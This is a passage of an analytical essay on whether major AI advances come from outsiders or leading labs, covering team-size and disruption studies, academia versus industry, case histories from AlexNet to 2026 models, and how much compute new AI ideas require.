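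Both tests have weaknesses. If a large team relied on 30 papers and the deletion leaves 10, a later author who cites the team's paper and one of the deleted 20 appears to have ignored its predecessors, so deletion may overcorrect. The new measure also depends on how often a paper is cited. If 100 papers cite only the reference, a paper with 10 citations can score at most 10 ÷ 110 = 0.09, but one with 1,000 citations can score up to 0.91. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, so the measure may succeed partly because it detects fame.

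Wu and two co-authors had already replied to earlier critics in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). The paper confirms that large teams look more disruptive over five years once a statistical model allows for reference-list length and citation counts. Small teams regain the advantage when the model counts citations over ten years or more, which Lin and colleagues attribute to slow recognition of small teams' work. But after shortening the reference lists, Huang and Xie find that large teams lead over every period from two to 30 years. The result therefore depends on how researchers correct for reference lists, and no correction so far is clean enough to settle it. For now, team size is weak evidence for or against outsiders.

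### Universities and companies in AI

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. They sorted teams by whether their members worked in universities, companies or both. They also used a list of 173 notable language and vision models, including ones that had set a performance record, had at least 1,000 citations or were widely used.

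| Measure | Comparison of all-academic and all-industry teams |
|---|---|
| Chance of being among the 10% most cited, papers from 2015 | Industry 74% higher |
| Average disruption index | Industry 42% higher |
| Median novelty (atypicality), papers from 2020 | Academia 2.8 times as high |
| Notable models, 2022 | Industry 25, academia 2 |

The disruption figure is the least reliable, because it uses the index that Huang and Xie criticise. The novelty gap remained after adjustment for team size, seniority and subfield. Mixed teams had the most citations, but their advantage over industry teams shrank after the same adjustments, and their papers were less novel than those of purely academic teams.

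A paper's novelty is not evidence that it made AI systems in general more capable. For example, one paper that Liang and colleagues class as highly atypical joined two distant literatures by applying an existing kind of neural network to chest X-rays. One that they class as highly cited introduced Adam, which became one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks. Of the four measures, the count of notable models is the closest to capability, and industry leads on it by more than twelve to one.

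That lead is recent, since universities still produced most of the models on the list in about 2012. By the production test, many companies were entrants to a field that academics led, and ten years later the positions had reversed. The people changed less than the institutions, because most industry researchers trained at universities, so counting by employer gives companies credit for some ideas and skills that came from academia.

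Within industry, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, measured which companies' methods the largest language models used. They took the methods described in a survey of such models, traced each to the paper that introduced it, and checked which of the methods appeared in the ten largest models with public documentation as of June 2023. Methods from Google, excluding its sister laboratory DeepMind, appeared most often. OpenAI's appeared about a third as often, followed by those of Meta and DeepMind. Google, OpenAI and Meta together produced most of the methods on the list.

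This is evidence that leading companies originate many of the important methods in the current approach, as well as scaling them up. But the count begins with methods that large models already use, so it cannot include an idea that the leaders overlooked. It also favours companies that train many large models, since a company tends to adopt its own methods. Crediting methods by affiliation can overstate a company's contribution. Cottier and colleagues assign layer normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, to Google, but its three inventors all worked at the University of Toronto, and only one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, also worked for Google. The list of leaders also includes OpenAI, which was an entrant when it was founded in 2015.

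### Insiders when the approach changes

These comparisons describe a field after a new approach has taken over. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, examine what happened to insiders during the change. They followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, before AlexNet's success brought deep learning into the mainstream. For each year up to 2022, they compared the text of each researcher's new papers with their earlier ones to calculate a persistence score from 0 to 100. A high score means that the researcher stayed close to past work.

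After 2012, a researcher who scored 10 points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences, but those papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Researchers who had published more in the previous year stayed closer to their old work. This resembles the replacement effect in disk drives, because the researchers with the most output to lose had the least reason to switch.

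When Bao and colleagues ranked each paper only against others on the same topic in the same year, about four-fifths of the penalty remained, so most of it does not seem to come from old topics going out of fashion. The penalty is small, however, and the evidence that persistence caused it is limited. When they matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones ranked only about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Many researchers also stopped appearing at the two conferences, but adjusting for this did not remove the penalty.

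The sample contains only people who were already publishing in the field, so it cannot show how much of the new approach came from newcomers. Among these insiders, those whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2012 and had less need to change direction. Some insiders were therefore well placed for the new approach before most of their colleagues took it seriously, and a forecaster who treated the field as a single incumbent would have missed them.

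The move from universities to companies fits the trend that Choi and colleagues found in patents, where the largest American firms' share of new combinations has risen since about 2000. But academics lead in novelty, which shows that the move has been much stronger for working models than for unusual ideas. Publication records may also become less reliable as companies take over more of the work, because a company can use a new method without publishing it. Paper counts would then understate how many new ideas come from the leading labs.

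## Who began and who scaled the main advances in AI

The history of advances in AI is more relevant to the present question than the history of typewriters or disk drives. The facts to establish for each advance are who originated it, whether the approach was new, how far it exceeded the earlier trend, and who led two years later. An organisation counts as an outsider if it was not among the leading makers of the kind of system that its advance replaced. This definition gives the same result as the production test in every case except DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had already made language models but was not among the leaders.

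### Image recognition and chess

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. A program got an image wrong if the right label was not among its five guesses. The best error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, and AlexNet reduced it to 16.4 per cent. (A version that also learned from extra images reached 15.3 per cent.) AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* treats the two earlier contests as the trend:

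earlier rate = 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year

jump = 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points

size of the leap = (9.4 ÷ 2.4) − 1 year elapsed ≈ 3 years

The raw percentage is a poor scale because it treats cutting errors from 50 to 49 per cent as equal to cutting them from 2 to 1 per cent, which is harder. The leap is four years when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six when measured by its reciprocal. All three figures depend on a trend of only two points. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point lower or higher, the figure based on the raw percentage would have been about 1.5 or 6.4 years.

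The approach was new to the contest, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* describes LeNet, a 1998 network of the same family, as pioneering work. The Toronto group made the idea work on a much larger scale, using graphics chips to process over a million labelled images. Google bought the group's start-up in 2013. Braindrip lists two successors from 2014, GoogLeNet from Google and VGG from Oxford, and GoogLeNet won that year's contest.

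Progress in computer chess was smoother. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the largest departure from the trend was equal to four years of progress. It came in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka took first place just as the association moved some programs to a faster computer. Other rating lists also jumped at that time without changing their hardware, so the new program and the faster computer probably both contributed. The Swedish list excludes Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, because it did not run on standard hardware.

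### Go and protein structure

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, entered two fields made up of small teams, Go and protein structure prediction, and took first place in both. It built on earlier work in each case.

Pascutto, in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, describes progress up to 2006 as very slow, with the best programs no stronger than an average amateur. Monte Carlo tree search then appeared. It judges a move by simulating many games that could follow it. By December 2014 researchers were adding deep learning. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) proposed using a network to suggest which moves a tree-search program should examine, and predicted that the combination could surpass every existing program. That month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported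 a network that predicted 55 per cent of expert players' moves. Without any search, it matched a leading program that simulated two million positions per move. Two of the paper's four authors worked at DeepMind and became leading members of the AlphaGo team.

AlphaGo combined the two methods and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. The idea was in print ten months before the match, and at least two other groups were adding neural networks to their Go programs at about the same time. DeepMind had more people and far more hardware than they did. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* compares a November 2014 event played on two-core laptops with the 1,202 processors AlphaGo used. In DeepMind's tests, changing only the hardware could move AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength.

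How far AlphaGo was ahead of trend is unclear, because nobody ran its rivals on similar hardware. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong program Crazy Stone, had expected a victory like AlphaGo's to take about another ten years. Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates that point to 2017, two years later than Yamashita predicted. DeepMind was still ahead two years after the Fan Hui match. Its October 2017 version won 89 of 100 games against its May version, which had defeated the world's top-ranked player.

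Progress in protein prediction is better measured. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, and each prediction is scored from 0 to 100. In 2018 DeepMind entered for the first time, with AlphaFold, and won the category for unfamiliar shapes. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the best score had risen about 1.8 times as much as in a typical recent contest. That is about 3.6 years of progress in two years, a leap of 1.6 years. Progress in those recent contests was already fast, after ten years in which it had been almost flat.

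AlQuraishi traced DeepMind's method to about seven years of academic work. A few weeks before the results, Jinbo Xu of the University of Chicago had published a similar idea, predicting the distances between parts of a protein and not just whether they touch. DeepMind seems to have arrived at this independently. It then used the whole range of likely distances to fold the protein directly, a simplification it discovered halfway through the contest. AlQuraishi credited about half of the improvement to simple ideas and half to engineering, and thought DeepMind would probably not have found the ideas without the resources to try so many. Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reports Xu's view that the approach was broadly similar to other teams'. DeepMind did, however, come from outside the drug industry. AlQuraishi, in a passage reproduced in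 Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 "What just happened?"* (2018), criticised the large drug companies for letting a firm with virtually no experience of molecular science beat them.

AlphaFold 2 was a much larger jump. At the 2020 contest its median score was 92.4, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while its predecessor had been best for about a third. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80 and the runners-up below 60. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalled that he had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. That gap of about eight years is relative to one well-informed forecast, not a fitted trend. Among the AI cases, only Coulom's forecast for Go implies a larger gap.

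DeepMind's lead in the method did not last. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details of its method, although Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts RoseTTAFold's accuracy at about 80 per cent, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. Nature's *After AlphaFold* reports that by 2022 the most successful entries all incorporated AlphaFold, so university groups were leading the contest with DeepMind's system. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* found a small gain in accuracy for single proteins between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by 2024. The predictions were already about as close to the experimental structures as experimental error allows.

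### The transformer, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, when the company was already a leader in language software. Google's translation service ran on recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. The transformer processes all the words at once, and it replaced the recurrent design.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates how much extra computing power the older designs would have needed to match the transformer. The median answer is 7.2 times, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Over nine years, better methods of all kinds had improved efficiency about 20,000-fold, which gives:

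years of progress = 9 × ln 7.2 ÷ ln 20,000 ≈ 1.8

The ends of the range correspond to about one year and three and a half years of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a much larger gain from the transformer, 352 times, because it extrapolates to the size of training runs in 2023 and the transformer's advantage grows with scale. At the same yearly rate, that gain equals a little over five years of progress. The paper attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. A forecaster in 2017 could not have seen most of that advantage, because nobody was yet training models large enough to show it.

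By 2019 Google and OpenAI were the leaders in building on the transformer, so OpenAI was already an incumbent when it released GPT-3 in June 2020. GPT-3 kept the basic design of its predecessor, GPT-2, but had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), up from 1.5 billion. Nobody has estimated how many years ahead of trend GPT-3 was, and the answer would depend on the skill measured, as Sempere's critics pointed out. By 2022 Google had trained a larger model, PaLM, which beat GPT-3 on most standard tests.

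ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a jump in use more than in capability. OpenAI took a model from the GPT-3 line, trained it on people's ratings of its answers and put it on a free website. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published that training method in 2017, and OpenAI had already used it in an earlier product. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) treats ChatGPT as a turning point comparable to GPT-3. That is reasonable for the industry, but the paper identifies turning points by how much the competitive landscape shifts, so its list can't be used to count leaps in performance. Two years after its launch, ChatGPT was still the most widely used chatbot.

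### Reasoning models and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what are now called reasoning models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2022 Google researchers had already popularised the idea of getting language models to write out intermediate steps, but training a model at scale to do it well was new.

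Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the size of the gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It fitted a curve relating the computing power used to train OpenAI's earlier models to their test scores, then used the curve to estimate how much GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to score as well as o1. On a test of advanced science questions, it would have needed roughly nine times as much. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from one to a hundred. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* puts the growth in computing power for training at about four times a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 1.7 years of that growth and a hundredfold gain 3.3 years. The estimate somewhat overstates o1's gain because o1 also uses more computing power each time it answers.

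Progress also sped up afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a coding test that allows models only five submissions and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress may have sped up less in other areas. A jump followed by faster growth fits the link Grace noticed between leaps and changes in growth rate.

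Several other developers released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Two years later, the leaders were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The follower that attracted the most attention was R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a single day, according to Baciak and colleagues, and shares in other technology companies also fell. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, about a tenth of its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guess. R1 roughly matched o1 on some tests but did not exceed the best models of its time, so the surprise was its cost and who could catch up, not a leap in capability. DeepSeek did contribute new methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that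 needs less computation and that other developers adopted. But the main idea was OpenAI's, and Epoch AI points out that the transformer-based language model, the laws relating size to performance, and reasoning models all came from the organisations with the most computing power.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the proofs of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

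Others saw less difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that a hacking version of GPT-5.5 was just as powerful in outside tests. Epoch AI offers two reasons for the disagreement about the ordinary version. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several older tests were too easy for both models to show a difference between them.

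The index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding new ones. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

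Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the trend was already very fast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) first estimated that AI hacking skills were doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months, and that both new models substantially exceeded the revised trend. If the 4.7-month rate carried over to Epoch's index, a seven-month lead would mean a model nearly three times as capable as expected. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

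Scale seems to explain most of Mythos Preview's gains in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, although the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. On that reading, Mythos Preview is an incumbent's extension of its existing approach, and knowing its size in advance would have made it less surprising.

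The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came from the same group of companies. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Nobody had a trend line for famous problems solved by AI, so we don't know how far these results were from trend. Two leading labs produced major proofs within seven weeks of each other, which suggests that general models had become strong enough and that a secret new method at one company is a less likely explanation.

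### Challengers to language models

A list of successful advances leaves out outsiders whose new approaches have not produced a general leap. The best-known recent examples are small models for the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. In 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, reported a score of 40 per cent on the first version of the puzzles with a model of 27 million parameters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, measured 32 per cent on puzzles it keeps private. It also found that the model's brain-inspired structure contributed little, and that most of the performance came from repeatedly revising the answer.

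Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's Montreal laboratory took that lesson further in *Less is More* (2025). Her 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly corrects its own draft answers. It scored 45 per cent on the first version of ARC and 8 per cent on the harder second version, better than several large language models of the time. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 54 per cent on the second version. The tiny model remains remarkable for its size, but it has to be trained on each type of puzzle and cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

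Two other designs have had even less effect on general performance so far. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose founders include one of the transformer's inventors, published its Continuous Thought Machine in May 2025. Each neuron keeps a short history of its inputs, and the network computes with the timing of the neurons' activity. The model labelled about 72 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess, well below the best systems, though Sakana said it was not trying to set records. Later that year Pathway, another start-up, described its Dragon Hatchling, in which connections between neurons strengthen during use and act as a working memory. At equal sizes of up to a billion parameters, it performed about as well as transformers of the same type as GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

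Investors have also put large sums into companies that want to replace language models or move well beyond them. Yann LeCun, who created LeNet, left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which also raised about $1 billion and wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of human text. Both companies are new, but their founders are among the most established people in AI. The strongest public models at the end of 2026 still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so none of the challengers has yet made a general leap.

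It is too early to count these designs as failures. The oldest is less than two years old, and fourteen years passed between LeNet and AlexNet.

### Counting the cases

| Advance | Who originated the idea | Who made it large and practical | Distance above trend | Ahead two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | LeCun and others | University of Toronto | 3 to 6 years | Google |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | University and DeepMind researchers | DeepMind | Disputed: from 2 years late to about 10 early | DeepMind |
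| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Google and OpenAI | About 2 years, or 5 at 2023 scale | Google and OpenAI |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Google (design), OpenAI (scale) | OpenAI | Not measured | Google |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | University groups and DeepMind | DeepMind | About 8 years ahead of one expert's forecast | University groups using AlphaFold |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI | Little jump in capability | OpenAI |
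| Reasoning models, 2024 | OpenAI, building on Google's work | OpenAI | About 1.7 years | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| R1, 2025 | OpenAI (method) | DeepSeek | None in capability | Too early to say |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 7 months | Too early to say |
| Mathematical proofs, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same | Not measured | Too early to say |

None of the ten advances has been measured as ten years ahead of a fitted trend. AlphaFold 2 comes closest, and AlphaGo would qualify only on the most pessimistic forecast. The ten are therefore important advances but not leaps in AI Impacts' sense, and their totals are not directly comparable with those for the *Great Eastern* or nuclear weapons.

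Sorting the cases by the organisation that produced the working system gives this result:

| | New approach | Scaling an existing approach |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Transformer, reasoning models | GPT-3, ChatGPT, Mythos Preview, mathematical proofs |
| **Outsider** | AlexNet, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 | R1 |

Outsiders made four of the ten advances, including three of the five that used a new approach. AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 could each go in the right-hand column instead, because they scaled up or combined ideas that others had published. Moving all three would leave outsiders with no new approaches on the list.

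The share of outsiders is just as sensitive to which advances are counted and who is classed as an outsider. DeepMind was new to Go and to proteins, but it was already one of the strongest deep-learning laboratories in the world and had Google's funding. Classing it as a leader reduces the outsiders to two in ten, and also dropping R1, which was not a leap, leaves only AlexNet among nine. Among the language-model advances from the transformer onwards, only R1 came from an outsider, which is one in seven. The share rises to five in ten if DeepMind remains an outsider and the two AI companies also count as outsiders to mathematics, where human mathematicians held the previous records.

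The choice of cases matters as much as the coding. Counting the first AlphaFold as a separate advance would raise the original count to five in 11. Including more of the leading labs' recent models would push the outsiders' share toward zero, because those labs release several a year. The challengers, four unproven designs and two new companies, do not change that share, but they lower the outsiders' success rate. Counted with the three outsiders whose new approaches succeeded, they make the rate three in nine. The true number of attempts must be far larger, because most unsuccessful designs never became known outside their field.

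Toronto's is the only small, modestly funded group on the list, and Google owned its company within months of the contest.

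## How much computing power new AI ideas need

A poorly funded team that wants to change AI has to pay for experiments that show its idea works and, if it means to lead, for a system large enough to make full use of the idea. For language models the experiments have often been cheap, but almost no university or small company can now afford the large system.

### What the first experiments cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute (computing power, usually counted in operations) used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. All 36 were used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, whose developers described their training in unusual detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model trained for the paper that introduced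 it.

The table gives five examples. The last column gives the cost of the operations on rented H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, assuming they run at a third of their full speed. The rental price comes from nanochat, an open project that trains a small language model in three hours on eight H100s for $73.

| Innovation | Originator | Operations | Rough cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into word fragments (2015) | University | 9 × 10¹⁸ | $25 |
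| Transformer (2017) | Company | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $100 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the transformer's main step (2022) | University | 6 × 10²⁰ | $1,600 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on how to divide compute between model size and data (2022) | Company | 1 × 10²³ | $270,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several word fragments at once (2024) | Company | 4 × 10²³ | $980,000 |

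Barnett then worked out that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if no team had been able to use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s per team would have allowed about the same share, although Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations.

The limits on operations and on chips rule out different innovations. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. But many of these nine spread a model across a large number of chips, so testing them requires those chips. One team used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. By a count from Barnett's table, a team under both limits could have produced only about a third of the 36.

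Companies produced 12 of the 18 innovations that took fewer than 10²¹ operations, including the transformer, so an idea that needs little computing power does not necessarily come from an outsider. Universities produced seven of all 36 innovations, and six of those seven took fewer than 10²¹ operations. This is probably partly because universities lacked money. It is also partly because four of the seven date from before 2020, when everybody's experiments were smaller.

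Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the number of operations used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. Computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. That would cost about $2.5 million at nanochat's rental price, which a well-funded start-up could pay but most university groups could not.

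These figures measure the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. People with more chips run bigger experiments, and Barnett expects that researchers under a compute cap would stop unpromising runs earlier and look for ideas that need less compute. But the figures leave out failed attempts, earlier work that an idea built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the true total is higher. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of compute holds back research at the leading labs.

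Barnett's list is also selective. It contains only published innovations that Meta or DeepSeek adopted, so it misses the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as good ideas that everyone ignored. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek produced five of the 17 innovations in its model. The list covers only the pretraining of language models. An approach that does not rely on that kind of training could need a quite different amount of compute, and Byrnes expects one that needs very little.

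### Gains that grow with scale

A small experiment can show that an idea works but greatly underestimate its value. Researchers compare two methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is 3 if the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same performance. Some gains stay the same at every scale, while others grow with scale.

Suppose an old method needs 100 times as much compute to halve its error, while a new method needs only 10 times as much. However, the new method wastes a lot of compute on small models, and the two methods have the same error at 100 units of compute.

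| Compute used by the new method | Its error | Compute the old method needs for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

A team with 10 units of computing power would find the new method ten times less efficient than the old one and would probably drop it, while a laboratory with 10,000 units would find it a hundred times more efficient.

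Researchers at MIT's FutureTech group looked for this effect in real language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the method for marking word order or the procedure for adjusting the network. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Going from an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain.

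Researchers trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the transformer's avoidable error by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent, so the gap widened as compute grew. Refinements made after 2017 hardly changed how quickly the transformer improved with more compute.

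The value of a decade of new methods therefore depends on how much computing power a developer has. The MIT researchers estimate that the gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 20-fold for a developer training with 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by recent standards, and 3,360-fold for one at the 2023 frontier. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the larger gain comes from two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla laws.

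The 3,360 figure is very uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the researchers extrapolated the curves far beyond the sizes they had trained. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's rates of improvement is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and suspects that better training data accounts for much of the progress. Byrnes, who says he has no expertise in training language models, reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that all improvements to the core method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably amount to less than a tenfold gain.

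The transformer was better than the LSTM at every size the MIT group tested. If the two fitted curves were extended to less compute, they would cross at around 10¹³ operations, a thousandth of the compute at which the fits begin. So a team with little compute could have discovered that the transformer was better, but not how much better it would become.

Other ideas do look harmful at small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides advances into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly at large scale. It tests several of each on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

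| Change | Class | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, a way to mark word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, in which each word looks back at only some earlier words | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

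A team with only enough compute for the smaller model would have rejected both of the compute-dependent changes. On the larger model, those changes did almost no harm but did not yet help. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes also shrank as the model grew, from 3.48 to 1.80 for the combination. The experiment tested only two model sizes, so it shows the direction of these trends more reliably than how large either kind of gain would eventually be.

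Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, drew a stronger conclusion in an Epoch AI article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He compares the combined gain of about 3.5 with gains of 10 to 50 or more from compute-dependent advances, and argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is true of the Chinchilla laws, which DeepMind's researchers used about 10²³ operations to find. OpenAI researchers had earlier recommended a different split between model size and data, partly because they had worked with small models, and the correction made little difference until training runs became very large. But the argument does not fit the invention of the transformer, which took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, although getting its full value required scale.

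The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects. Both points favour the leading labs, because researchers with hundreds of chips and good judgement can extrapolate from experiments that an outsider could not run.

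Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, describes many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering out poor training data helped small models but became counterproductive with enough compute. An outsider's result on a small model, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea will matter at the frontier.

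Scale may also make good ideas easier to notice. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, so a large developer could hardly miss it. Mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a network for each word, may be another example. The MIT group assumed a fixed gain of 2, but two other studies cited by Forethought found gains that rose with compute, one reaching 7 at 10²² operations and the other 20 at 10²⁰. Training models to reason probably needs scale too, because rewarding successful attempts works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the next important idea is like these, the developers with the most compute will be the first to see its benefit, even if somebody else thought of it earlier.

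### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Byte-pair encoding and FlashAttention came from universities, but no university leads in language models. Industry made nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and *Epoch AI's* database listed none from academia that year, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The same paper estimates that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months. That is much faster than the growth in Barnett's experiments.

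Developers can partly make up for having less compute by using it more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama 3.1 model that performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek still used a lot of compute by a university's standards, since eight chips would have needed about 40 years to do the same work.

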